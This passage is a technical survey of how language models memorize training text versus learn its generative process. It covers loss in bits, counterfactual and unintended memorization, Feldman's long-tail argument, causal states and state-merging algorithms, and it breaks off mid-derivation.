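# Memorizing Training Text and Learning the Process That Generates It: The Evidence from Language Models

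## What it means to memorize text and to learn the process behind it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it by adjusting it until it predicts a very large collection of documents, the training set, well. The model can improve its predictions by storing particular passages closely enough to reproduce them, which is memorization. It can also learn regularities, such as grammar, arithmetic or the usual shape of a news story, that hold just as well for documents outside the training set. Predicting those other documents correctly is generalization. The regularities come from whatever produces the text, which researchers call the generative process. They describe it as a probability distribution over sequences, often with hidden causes behind the visible words.

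*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* recounts how, about ten years ago, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image classifiers that generalized well could also memorize entirely random labels. This undermined the classical view that memorization and generalization were opposed, which arose because learning theory couldn't guarantee that a model flexible enough to memorize arbitrary data would predict anything else. We therefore can't infer much about what a network has learned from its ability to memorize its training set.

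### Next-token prediction and the loss in bits

Language models process text as tokens, pieces about the size of a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, a model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and charges a penalty, the loss: minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, one quarter costs 2 bits, and 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. For a whole document the penalties add up:

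loss = −Σₜ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that a standard method called arithmetic coding can use a model's predictions to compress a text into a file whose length in bits almost exactly equals the model's total loss on that text, so lowering the loss amounts to shortening the file. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, used this to grade 80 models on text published in July 2026. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, compressed news to 7.46% of its original size, or about 0.6 bits per byte against 8 in the plain file. It compressed English fiction to 9.17% and C++ code to 3.16%. Having whole older documents memorized would help little with text that new, so most of the saving has to come from regularities the model learned. Some of it probably comes from memorized stock phrases and boilerplate, and Tan and colleagues caution that a recent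 publication date does not guarantee a clean test.

Training adjusts a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them (Kimi, 2026). How much of its training text a model can store depends on the number of parameters relative to the amount of text. The earlier *Kimi K2* (2025) had 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 15 tokens per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, close to 1,900 per parameter. A model with that ratio cannot store all its training text word for word.

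### One task, two solutions

A small task illustrates the difference between storing and learning. A model receives a string of zeros and ones, one to ten digits long, and must predict whether the number of ones is odd. There are 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 such strings, and the training set contains all of them. Guessing has a loss of 1 bit per answer, or 2,046 bits in total.

A lookup table with 2,046 entries, each pairing a string with its answer, brings that loss to zero. A machine with two states, "even" and "odd", does too. The machine starts in "even", switches state when it reads a 1, stays in the same state when it reads a 0, and gives its final state as the answer. On the string 0110, it passes through even, odd, even and even. It needs one bit of memory while it runs, and its full description is four transitions and two outputs.

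These two solutions both have a training loss of zero, so the loss cannot distinguish them. A measure that also counted the size of the model would, because the table uses 2,046 bits to save 2,046 bits, while the machine saves the same amount with about six bits of rules. Neither the training loss nor the code length that Tan and colleagues report includes the size of the model.

The table and the machine differ on an eleven-digit string: the table has no entry for it, so its answer would be a guess, while the machine answers correctly, as it would for a string of a million digits. The training data don't determine which answers a network will give here. There are 2,048 eleven-digit strings and so 2^2,048 ways of answering them, all compatible with a perfect score on the shorter strings. It takes an experiment to find out which solution a real network learns, but a network can clearly learn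 the machine. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a small network on exactly these shorter strings, and it came to answer correctly on strings as long as 10,000 digits.

Ordinary text has its own version of the lookup table. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, points out that if a model could represent any function whatever, the lowest possible training loss would belong to a pure table of counts:

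p(next token | context) = (times the context and that token occur together) / (times the context occurs)

Most contexts of 20 or more tokens occur only once in a training set, so the table puts all its probability on the single continuation that followed. It makes no prediction for a context that never occurred. Izzo compared this table with the Pythia models, a family of research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and a public training set. The sample balanced short and long contexts, and rare and common ones. A model's probabilities matched the table almost perfectly on about 20% of the sample, but differed greatly from it on a long tail of other contexts. Even the matches are ambiguous evidence of storage, because when a context occurs thousands of times, the counts come close to the true probabilities, and a model that had learned the process would match them too.

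### The training set, its distribution and what lies outside

A training set is a finite sample from a distribution that would also yield endless other documents. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that only reproduces random documents from an error-free training set. The program would never state a falsehood, but it would fail as a model of the distribution because it gives every document outside the training set a probability of zero, which makes its loss in bits infinite.

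Fresh text is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training text, and off-distribution if it comes from a different one, such as longer strings or new kinds of task. A model that succeeds in-distribution can still fail off-distribution, as the odd-or-even task shows. If the experimenter withholds 200 of the 2,046 strings at random and tests on those, the lookup table fails because it has no entries for them. A machine that tracks odd and even correctly but stops reading after the tenth digit needs 21 states and passes this test perfectly. On eleven-digit strings, however, it is right only when the last digit is a zero.

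| Solution | Training strings | Withheld strings, up to ten digits | Eleven-digit strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, guessing where it has no entry | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Machine that stops after ten digits | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Two-state machine | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Length marks exactly where the training distribution ends for strings of digits, but nobody can draw such a precise boundary for natural text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Every word in the question is common, but training data may rarely contain the question itself, and some models may answer it wrongly.

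### Natural text has no clean line

Unlike the odd-or-even task, which consists only of a rule, natural text is full of facts that no rule will produce. The standard example in Kalai and colleagues' analysis is a person's birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one and no pattern in the data that picks out the right one. A model has to store the date, which takes about 8.5 bits, and a better grasp of English won't reduce that number. Einstein's birthday appears many times in a training set, and large models seldom get it wrong. Someone else's may appear once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model has just been trained on text and its probabilities are well calibrated, its error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appeared exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appeared once, we should expect the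 model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Users want the model to memorize facts like these, and the errors occur because it memorizes too few of them.

Addition is at the other end. A table of sums for all pairs of numbers below 1,000 needs a million entries, while the procedure that children learn covers those pairs and every larger one. But a given model may not actually compute its sums. Morris and colleagues use the example of a training document that asks for 2^100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that later outputs those digits may have calculated them or memorized them, and the output would be the same either way. Some evidence also suggests that arithmetic in real models is not purely computed. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) looked for signatures of different tasks in a model's weights, and placed both arithmetic and fact retrieval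 somewhere between reciting long passages and reasoning afresh.

A few words of text often contain both a rule and an exception to it. English speakers can form "jumped" from "jump" by rule, but they have to memorize "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, built a mathematical model of this situation. A fixed rule supplies most of the training labels, the rest are random, and the learner isn't told which are which. They show that a single network with enough spare parameters can recover the rule and also store the random labels. In the simpler networks, the training settings that best recover the rule can make recall of the random labels worse. Deeper networks, which they tested on images, largely avoided this trade-off.

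We can reproduce this with the digit strings by reversing the answers for 20 of the 2,046 strings. The most compact solution is then the two-state machine plus a list of exceptions. Naming one string out of 2,046 takes 11 bits, so the list takes about 220 bits, still far less than the full table. A model with this kind of solution has both learned the process and memorized part of the training set, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two it really did.

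Completing a famous quotation can take both memorization and a general knowledge of English. After "To be, or not to", anyone with a feel for English could supply "be", but "that is the question" is much harder to guess without knowing *Hamlet*. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, found the same mixture among the passages that Pythia models reproduce word for word. Most were texts with many copies in the training set, such as software licenses and Bible verses. Others followed a pattern with only one sensible continuation, like a list of rising numbers, and a model could complete those without having seen them. The rest were neither common nor obviously patterned, and their share grew from 4.49% of the reproduced passages in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. To estimate how much of a quotation a model has stored, we can take the number of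 bits needed to encode it under a good general model of English and subtract the number needed under the model in question. Morris and colleagues base their formal definition of memorization on a comparison of this kind.

### Three questions that people run together

Disputes about memorization tend to merge three questions: what the weights hold, what someone can get out of them, and what the model does with new input. In the odd-or-even task, a user who tries only strings of up to ten digits gets the same 2,046 answers from the table and from the machine. The user can't tell from those answers which of the two the model contains, or how it will respond to a string of eleven digits.

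A model's weights can contain information that nobody manages to get out. In *The Files are in the Computer*, a paper on copyright, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) count a piece of training data as memorized when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion can be recovered from the model by any means. They distinguish this from extraction, where a user sets out to obtain the copy, and from regurgitation, where the model outputs it regardless of what the user intended. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) object that the presence of information is a weak test. An encrypted file contains as much information as the unencrypted one, but if no one has the key, arguably no one would treat it as a usable copy. They add that extraction always depends on what the tester already has. For example, researchers recovered passages of *The Great Gatsby*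 by prompting with other passages from the book.

Language models store many facts that they cannot readily produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. Letting models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not answer directly. The encoding test also relies on output, though under very favorable prompting, so it can miss facts stored in the weights. *Inside-Out* (2025) examined internal signals instead. In three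 models, a scoring method that used the model's internals identified correct answers better than any method limited to outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%.

Conversely, a model can output text that it never stored as such. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the model could complete word for word from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training set and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of them. Near-copies and shorter overlapping fragments had remained in the training set, and some sequences were easy to predict. When the team also removed looser matches, the share fell to about 1%. That drop suggests that most of the 40% came from stored fragments that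 the first filter had missed, and a smaller part came from prediction based on general patterns.

Neither of the other answers determines how a model behaves on new input. A model could keep the full table for strings of up to ten digits and run the two-state machine on everything longer. It would have memorized its entire training set and would still never make a mistake. Stored text can also cause errors. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes tests in which researchers changed the logic of a well-known brainteaser so that the answer became easy. Models often gave the answer to the original puzzle. The essay suggests that such errors are probably limited to puzzles close to familiar ones and do little harm elsewhere. That may be right, but the brainteasers alone cannot establish it.

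Each kind of evidence is better suited to some of these questions than to others. Extraction shows what someone can get out of a model, which is the minimum that the weights hold. Experiments that measure storage capacity or edit the weights test the contents more directly. Comparing a model's output with the training corpus shows how much of that output short stored sequences could account for. The best evidence about how a model handles new input comes from models trained on processes whose rule the experimenter knows, from training runs in which the model generalizes only long after it has fitted its examples, and from fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, developers train a finished model further on a small set of examples, and they can then test it in situations unlike those examples.

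## Theory: counting the bits a model keeps about its training set

Morris and colleagues define unintended memorization as the information a trained model holds about its training set, measured in bits, minus the part that knowledge of the generative process would supply. They call the subtracted part generalization.

### Information about a training set

Their first version uses entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify one outcome of a random process using the best possible code. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy. X is the training set, M is the trained model and P is the generative process. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty of an observer who knows neither the training set nor the process, and H(X | M) is the uncertainty that remains after the observer has examined the model.

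total memorization = H(X) − H(X | M)

Now suppose the observer understands the process perfectly from the start. The grammar and the general patterns in the model are no longer news, so the model helps only with what the process leaves open:

unintended memorization = H(X | P) − H(X | P, M)

Generalization is the total minus this amount. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, had already defined the same quantity as I(X; M | P), the information that the model and the training set share once the process is known. They wanted to prove how much any accurate learner must store, whereas Morris and colleagues wanted to measure real models. A model can't hold more information than it takes to write the model down, so it makes sense to ask how many bits a parameter can store.

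### Code lengths for a single text

Entropy describes a distribution, but people usually want to know whether a model has memorized one particular text. For a single text, Morris and colleagues replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the text. As Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, point out, no general method can compute it. In practice, Morris and colleagues use the text's code length under a model, which is the model's total loss on it in bits. A reference model stands in for knowledge of the process. When the observer has both models, they take whichever gives the text the shorter code:

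unintended memorization of x = L_ref(x) − min(L_ref(x), L_model(x)), where L(x) = −log₂ p(x)

In this invented example, a sentence has ten tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536, so encoding it without any knowledge of language takes 16 bits per token, or 160 in all. The reference model encodes the sentence in 60 bits and the trained model in 12. The unintended memorization is 60 − 12 = 48 bits, so the trained model gives the sentence a probability 2^48 times as high as the reference does. Unintended memorization and generalization together total 160 − 12 = 148 bits, which leaves 100 for generalization. The table adds two more sentences of the same length.

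| Sentence | Reference model | Trained model | Unintended memorization | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line from an obituary | 60 bits | 12 bits | 48 bits | 100 bits |
| Stock legal phrase | 14 bits | 12 bits | 2 bits | 146 bits |
| Line the model predicts badly | 60 bits | 75 bits | 0 bits | 85 bits |

The trained model is equally likely to output the obituary line and the legal phrase, each about once in 4,096 attempts. Someone who counted only successful extractions would therefore treat them alike, although the obituary line involves 48 bits of unintended memorization and the legal phrase 2.

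With an artificial grammar, the reference can be exact. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses strings of six tokens from a vocabulary of 60. Encoding a string takes 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits with uniform guessing and 20.93 bits with perfect knowledge of the grammar. If a model encodes a familiar string in 15 bits, for example, 14.51 bits of the reduction could come from the grammar alone, but the other 5.93 must come from knowledge of that particular string.

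### Training with and without the text

Another way to find out what a document contributed to a model is to train again without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a text x as a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = average performance on x after training with x − average performance on x after training without x

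To avoid retraining separately for every document, they took about two million documents from each of three corpora and trained 400 small models per corpus, each on a random quarter of those documents. About 100 models therefore trained on any given document, and about 300 did not. They measured performance as the share of tokens that a model's top guess got right. A press release in capital letters had a memorization score of 0.65, and a news report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. An automatically written article on stock options, with many near-copies in the corpus, scored 0.04. Very garbled texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them couldn't predict them.

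The models may have stored the options article despite its low score. Removing one copy of a template leaves the others in place, so a model may reproduce a software license in full even though each copy's counterfactual memorization is close to zero. The models also trained on their data 60 times and began to overfit after about five passes. Large models usually train on most of their text far fewer times, so the scores probably don't apply directly to them.

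Training 400 copies of a frontier model to estimate counterfactual memorization is impractical. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) need only two models. They split a dataset randomly into halves, train a model on each half with the same recipe, and take the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to a text from one of the halves. Averaged over many random splits, this difference equals the text's counterfactual memorization, measured in log-probability, but a single pair of models gives a noisy estimate.

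The same work includes a good test of whether such measures distinguish memorizing from learning a rule. The team fine-tuned models on invented files about job applicants, in which an unstated rule determined each applicant's portal number from six details in the file. Only the difficulty of the rule changed between versions. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and had memorized almost nothing about individual portal numbers by the time they predicted held-out data best. When they couldn't find the rule, they tied the numbers to the applicants' names and ID codes, and the memorization scores rose.

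Tiwari and colleagues measure memorization without retraining. They compare how likely a continuation is after its own opening words with its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. This accounts for continuations that are likely after many openings, since a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because that name is common. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55–90% of the sequences that earlier methods would label as memorized were not specific to their openings. On 50 passages for which the team also retrained models, their measure and the retraining-based one had a correlation of 0.71. However, both probabilities come from the same model, so the method would misclassify a memorized phrase as merely common if the model produces it after many different openings.

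### When rare cases have to be memorized

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that for some kinds of data a learner can't be accurate without unintended memorization. The argument concerns labels, and Feldman calls a label memorized if the learner gets it right when the example is in the training set but probably wouldn't otherwise.

The data in this argument are a mixture of many small categories, such as bird species photographed from different angles. In a training set of n examples, some categories appear exactly once. If such a category makes up about 1/n of all data, remembering its one example is useful because more like it will probably turn up. If the category is far rarer, the example is an outlier and remembering it gains practically nothing. A learner that has seen a category only once can't tell which case it is in, so it has to memorize the outliers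 too or lose accuracy on the categories likely to appear again.

Feldman puts a price on each example that appears once and that the learner gets wrong:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of such mistakes)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a category, and the averages are over the frequencies it might have. The chance of seeing a category exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. So τ₁ is the expected frequency of a category that appeared exactly once, which is also the chance that the next example will belong to it.

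With n = 10,000 training examples, one of Feldman's cases has 5,000 common categories, each making up one in 10,000 of the data, and 50 million rare ones, each making up one in 100 million. A training set will contain about 1,840 common categories exactly once, and about 5,000 rare ones. A category that appears once therefore has a 27% chance of being common, and τ₁ is about 0.27/n. A learner that gets 5,000 of the examples from these categories wrong will have an error rate at least 13 percentage points above the best achievable. A learner told which categories were rare could ignore them all and add at most 0.01 points to its error rate.

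A more realistic case is the Zipf distribution, where the second most common category is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 categories and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one in their category, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses the labels of these examples gets 90% of them wrong. This adds roughly 0.47 × 0.17 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, to the lowest achievable error, which is about 15%.

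The conclusion depends on the assumption that a good part of the data lies in categories with frequencies near 1/n. Feldman proves that if every category is either much more common or much rarer than that, ignoring the examples that appear once barely reduces a learner's accuracy, however many there are. The conclusion also depends on the label being hard to predict from the rest of the data, because a learner that can work out the label from other examples doesn't need to memorize it.

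Brown and colleagues extend the argument from labels to whole examples. In one of their tasks, meant as a simplified version of language modeling, each of many sources has its own string of random bits. A training example names a source and gives the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, with some bits flipped by noise. Given a new beginning from a source, the learner must predict the next bit. That bit could be at any position, so a learner with only one example from a source has to keep all of that example. This includes the flipped bits, because the learner can't distinguish them from the correct ones.

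Suppose noise flips 10% of the bits and the learner saw 500 of them. An observer who knows the true string is still uncertain about which bits flipped, by about 0.47 bits per position. A model that stores the example exactly removes all of this uncertainty, which amounts to about 235 bits of unintended memorization from a single example, and none of it helps with prediction. Brown and colleagues prove that any learner close enough to the best achievable accuracy must store nearly all the information about examples of this kind. In experiments on a related classification task, they trained simple classifiers and recovered an average of over 97% of the bits of such examples just by querying the classifiers.

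This result also depends on the learner having too little data. If the sources are equally common and there are as many examples as sources, about 37% of the examples are the only one from their source. With twice as many examples, the share falls to about 14%. With enough data it reaches zero, and the learner no longer needs to memorize. A learner that knew the process from the start could write down the best predictor with no unintended memorization. The proofs also assume that knowing one source's string doesn't help predict another's, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language. They expect a weaker version of the result to hold without this assumption.

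According to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far these settings resemble typical datasets. The conclusion also fails for some problems. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) shows that for a family of convex learning problems, one can replace a learner that memorizes with one that doesn't and has a comparable generalization error. For language models, the argument seems most convincing for facts like the birthday that appears in a single obituary. It is weaker for most of the sentences around the date, which a model can largely predict from other obituaries.

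### The answer depends on the reference

In the worked example, the obituary line took 60 bits to encode under the reference model. A reference trained on more obituaries might encode it in 25 bits, and the unintended memorization would drop from 48 bits to 13, although neither the trained model nor the line had changed. If the new reference had trained on that very obituary, it might need only 5 bits, and the unintended memorization would be zero. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) makes the general objection that when a model gives a text more probability than a reference does, it may have trained on the text, learned reusable patterns better, or both. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that the problem is especially serious in fine-tuning. A general-purpose reference hasn't learned the new task, so a model that has learned it well will appear to have memorized even examples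 it never trained on.

Morris and colleagues have a complete reply for one kind of data, random strings. When they train models on these strings, they know the process exactly and it has no regularities to learn, so every bit that a model saves is unintended memorization. For natural text, they use a reference model of the same size as the one under test and a larger "oracle" model as stand-ins for the process. They also connect the choice of reference to usable information, which counts only what a given class of predictors can exploit. Using two references shows how much the estimate depends on that choice, but the true value may not lie between the two estimates. If both references miss a pattern that the trained model has learned, both estimates will be too high.

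It is unclear what the true process of natural text includes. If it is English in general, a model that can complete Hamlet's speech has memorized it. If it is everything people put on the web, the speech is one of its frequent outputs, and an observer who knew the process perfectly would also know the speech.

The choice of baseline can reverse an experiment's findings. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained models repeatedly on strings from artificial grammars and compared three measures of memorization. The first counts a string as memorized when its loss falls below a fixed threshold. The second, counterfactual memorization, compares the string's loss with that of a model trained equally long without the string. Their own measure, contextual memorization, is stricter and compares the string's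 loss with the lowest loss it ever reaches when left out of training. Under the fixed threshold, the most frequent of three strings was memorized first. The other two measures gave the opposite order, because frequent strings share more rules with the rest of the data, so a model can learn more about them from other strings. When the team enlarged the training set, memorization rose under the fixed threshold and fell under the other two measures.

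Ghosh and colleagues also found that by the time the models predicted unseen strings best, they had already memorized some of their training strings, and in one language nearly all of them. They conclude that some memorization is unavoidable in learning a language well, but their experiments establish this only for the training methods they tried. Their own alternative to ordinary training, which temporarily drops strings the model has already learned, reduced contextual memorization, and the resulting models predicted unseen strings at least as well.

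The definition would have a problem even if we knew the process exactly. In the odd-or-even task of the previous section, the rule determines all 2,046 answers, so an observer who knows the rule has nothing left to learn from the model. The unintended memorization of the answers is therefore zero for both the two-state machine and the lookup table. The formula classes the table's stored answers as generalization, even though the table fails on longer strings. Counterfactual memorization distinguishes the two. If we leave one string out of training, the table can only guess its answer, with a loss of 1 bit, while a learner that finds the machine from the remaining strings still gets it right.

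Ghosh and colleagues describe a human version of this, in which a German speaker and an English speaker both learn a German paragraph by heart. Suppose the paragraph takes 200 bits to encode for someone fluent in German and 900 for someone who knows none. With fluent German as the reference, both speakers hold 200 bits of unintended memorization. If we instead use what each speaker could have predicted beforehand as the reference, the German speaker memorized 200 bits and the English speaker 900. The second comparison fits the ordinary meaning of learning by rote much better, and it predicts who will cope with a new German paragraph. But for a language model, it requires retraining without the text, which outsiders usually can't do.

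## Theory: merging histories that predict the same future

The lookup table and the two-state machine give the same 2,046 answers, but the table keeps every string separate, while the machine puts 0110 and 11 in the same state. Both strings contain an even number of ones, so adding the same digits to either will lead to the same answer. Physicists and computer scientists have built a theory of prediction around merging histories, here the digits read so far, that lead to the same predictions. The theory gives a fairly exact meaning to learning the process behind a text.

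### Causal states

A history is everything a process has produced up to now. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, put two histories in the same class when both give the same probability to every possible continuation:

past ~ past′ when P(future | past) = P(future | past′)

These classes are the causal states of the process. The word "causal" is a little misleading, because the definition involves only probabilities and no physical mechanism.

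*Optimal Causal Inference* (Still, Crutchfield and Ellison, 2007) works through several small processes. One of them, the Golden Mean Process, generates a sequence of zeros and ones in which a 0 is always followed by a 1, and a 1 is followed by either digit with equal probability. Earlier digits don't change these probabilities, so histories that end in 0 form one causal state and histories that end in 1 form the other.

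Another, the Even Process, produces 1s only in blocks of even length, with 0s between the blocks. If the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd, the next digit must be a 1, and if it is even, the next digit is a coin toss. This process also has two main causal states, but no fixed number of recent digits is always enough to tell them apart. If the last eight digits are all 1s, for example, we have to look further back to find where the block began.

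Two histories belong to the same causal state only if they predict the same whole continuation, not just the same next digit. A third process writes digits in groups of three, where the first two are coin tosses and the third is 1 exactly when those two differ. The next digit is a coin toss both at the start of a group and after its first digit. However, if that first digit was a 0, the next two digits must be equal, while at the start of a group they needn't be, so the two situations are different causal states.

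A causal state and the next digit together determine the next causal state. If the same digit could lead two histories in one state to different predictions, the probabilities of continuations beginning with that digit would already differ between them, and they would not be in the same state. So the causal states form a machine that can read a text one digit at a time, like the two-state machine for odd and even.

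Replacing a history with its causal state loses no predictive information, since the state by definition gives the same prediction as the full history. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove in a longer paper, *Computational Mechanics*, that no smaller summary can do this. Any summary sorts histories into classes. If a class mixes histories from two causal states, its prediction is an average of two different distributions, and the uncertainty of that combined distribution is greater than the average uncertainty of the original two. For example, merging the two states of the Golden Mean Process gives a single state that predicts a 1 with probability two thirds, and our uncertainty about the next digit rises from 0.667 to 0.918 bits.

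A summary that predicts as well as the full history can therefore only keep the causal states whole or split them. Splitting them, for example by separating histories that end in 01 from those that end in 11, stores more about the past without improving any prediction.

### Statistical complexity

The entropy of the causal states is called the statistical complexity of the process. It is the average number of bits about the past that a perfect predictor has to carry forward:

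statistical complexity = H(S) = −Σ P(σ) log₂ P(σ)

S is the current causal state, and the sum runs over its possible values σ. The two states of the Golden Mean Process have probabilities of one third and two thirds, so its statistical complexity is 0.918 bits. Splitting the second state as above gives three equally common classes, which store 1.585 bits. A table of all three-digit histories stores about 2.25 bits, although all three representations predict equally well.

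Predictive information is the number of bits the past gives about the future. It can never exceed the statistical complexity, but it can be much smaller. The Even Process and the Golden Mean Process both have a statistical complexity of 0.918 bits, but the predictive information is 0.918 bits in the Even Process and only 0.25 bits in the Golden Mean Process.

Statistical complexity measures how much information a predictor must store while processing a sequence, regardless of which strings it learned from. It is a property of the process, unlike unintended memorization, which is a property of a trained model.

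Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) note in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* that most random processes need infinitely many causal states, including some generated by machines with only a few hidden states. If natural text is like this, every model of it has to merge some histories that predict different futures.

### From a tree of training strings to a machine with loops

The definition of causal states assumes we know the process. State-merging algorithms look for a similar machine from a set of examples alone. They first arrange the training strings in a prefix tree, where each string is a path from the root and strings with the same opening share the first part of their path. As von Berg and Aichernig (2025) explain in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, the tree describes exactly the observed strings. For the odd-or-even task it has 2,047 nodes, one for each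 string and one for the root, so it is the lookup table in another form.

The algorithm then looks for pairs of nodes to merge into one state. If both nodes have a branch for the same digit, the nodes at the ends of those branches must merge too, and so on down the tree. The algorithm rejects the original merge if any of these merges would combine an "even" answer with an "odd" one.

In the odd-or-even tree, the root can merge with the node for 0, because an extra 0 at the front never changes an answer. The branch between them becomes a loop from the root to itself. The node for 1 can't merge with the root because its answer is "odd", so it becomes a second state. The node for 10 then merges with the node for 1, and the node for 11 merges with the root. Merging two nodes also merges the matching nodes below them, and the 2,047 nodes end up as two states with four transitions.

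The tree had no path for an eleven-digit string, but the machine can repeat its loops as often as necessary. Hammerschmidt, State and Verwer (2017), in *Human in the Loop*, describe such loops as the source of generalization in state merging, because they let a machine accept infinitely many strings, whereas a tree accepts only those it was trained on.

This works because the training set contains every string of up to ten digits. If it contained only 0 (even), 1 (odd) and 111 (odd), the node for 11 would have no answer. It could merge with the root, which leads to the odd-or-even rule, or with the node for 1, which leads to a machine that answers "odd" for every string of ones. Both mergers fit all three examples and have the same evidence, that 1 and 111 have matching answers, but the resulting machines give different answers for 11.

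In such cases the outcome depends on the order in which the algorithm tries its mergers. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) points out that RPNI, the classic algorithm of this kind, does not fully specify that order. Later variants score each possible merger by the amount of evidence for it and carry out the best one first, which helps only if the data contain such evidence. Hammerschmidt and colleagues sampled 1,000 sequences from a known machine and ran a scoring algorithm on them. The algorithm carried out two mergers with a score of zero, which produced a wrong machine that generalized too far. When they required a minimum score, the algorithm recovered the original machine.

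*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) reviews the theory of characteristic sets, which are collections of examples that guarantee a learner can identify the true machine once it has seen them all. For an arbitrary dataset, finding an exact solution is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical algorithms therefore accept the best merger available at each step, though it may be wrong.

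Text rarely has a single correct continuation, so for text the algorithm has to compare frequencies. Baumgartner and Verwer (2026), in *PAC learning PDFA from data streams*, describe the test in a widely used algorithm called Alergia. It keeps two histories apart if, for some continuation,

|c₁/n₁ − c₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times the two histories occurred, c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of times the continuation came next, and α sets how strict the test is. Suppose α is 0.05, and a 1 came next 9 times out of 90 after one history and 3 times out of 10 after the other. The two proportions differ by 0.20 and the threshold is 0.57, so the algorithm may merge the histories. With ten times as much data and the same proportions, the threshold drops to 0.18 and the algorithm keeps them apart.

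A merger can thus result from too little data and later prove wrong. Baumgartner and Verwer's own method reads data as a stream and can undo mergers when new counts contradict them. In their experiments, this ability was crucial to getting good results with the Alergia test.

### A limit on memory

The mergers so far happened because the data did not show a difference between two histories. A limit on memory can force a merger even when the data clearly show a difference.

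Still and colleagues let a model assign histories to internal states R in any way, including by chance with fixed probabilities. They look for the assignment that maximizes

I(R; future) − λ I(past; R)

I(R; future) is the predictive information, the number of bits the state provides about what comes next. I(past; R) is the stored information, the number of bits the state stores about what came before. If every history belongs to just one state, the stored information equals the entropy of the states. λ sets how much predictive information an extra stored bit must add to be worthwhile. At λ = 0.1, it must add more than 0.1 bits.

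With all quantities in bits, the best assignment satisfies the rule

P(state | past) = P(state) × 2^(−D/λ) / Z

D is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the future using the state's prediction instead of the history's own, so a higher D means a worse fit. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If two states are equally common, and D is 0.1 bits for one and 0.3 bits for the other, then at λ = 0.1 the history goes to the better-fitting state 80% of the time. At λ = 0.01, it goes to the other state only about once in a million times.

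Each state's prediction is in turn an average over the histories assigned to it. A solver therefore alternates between assigning histories to states and recomputing the states' predictions until both stop changing.

Still and colleagues prove that as λ shrinks toward zero, the solution becomes exactly the causal states. At λ = 0 itself, the result breaks down. Only predictive information counts then, and every summary that predicts perfectly has the same score. The causal states beat any other perfect summary by

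λ × (entropy of its states − statistical complexity)

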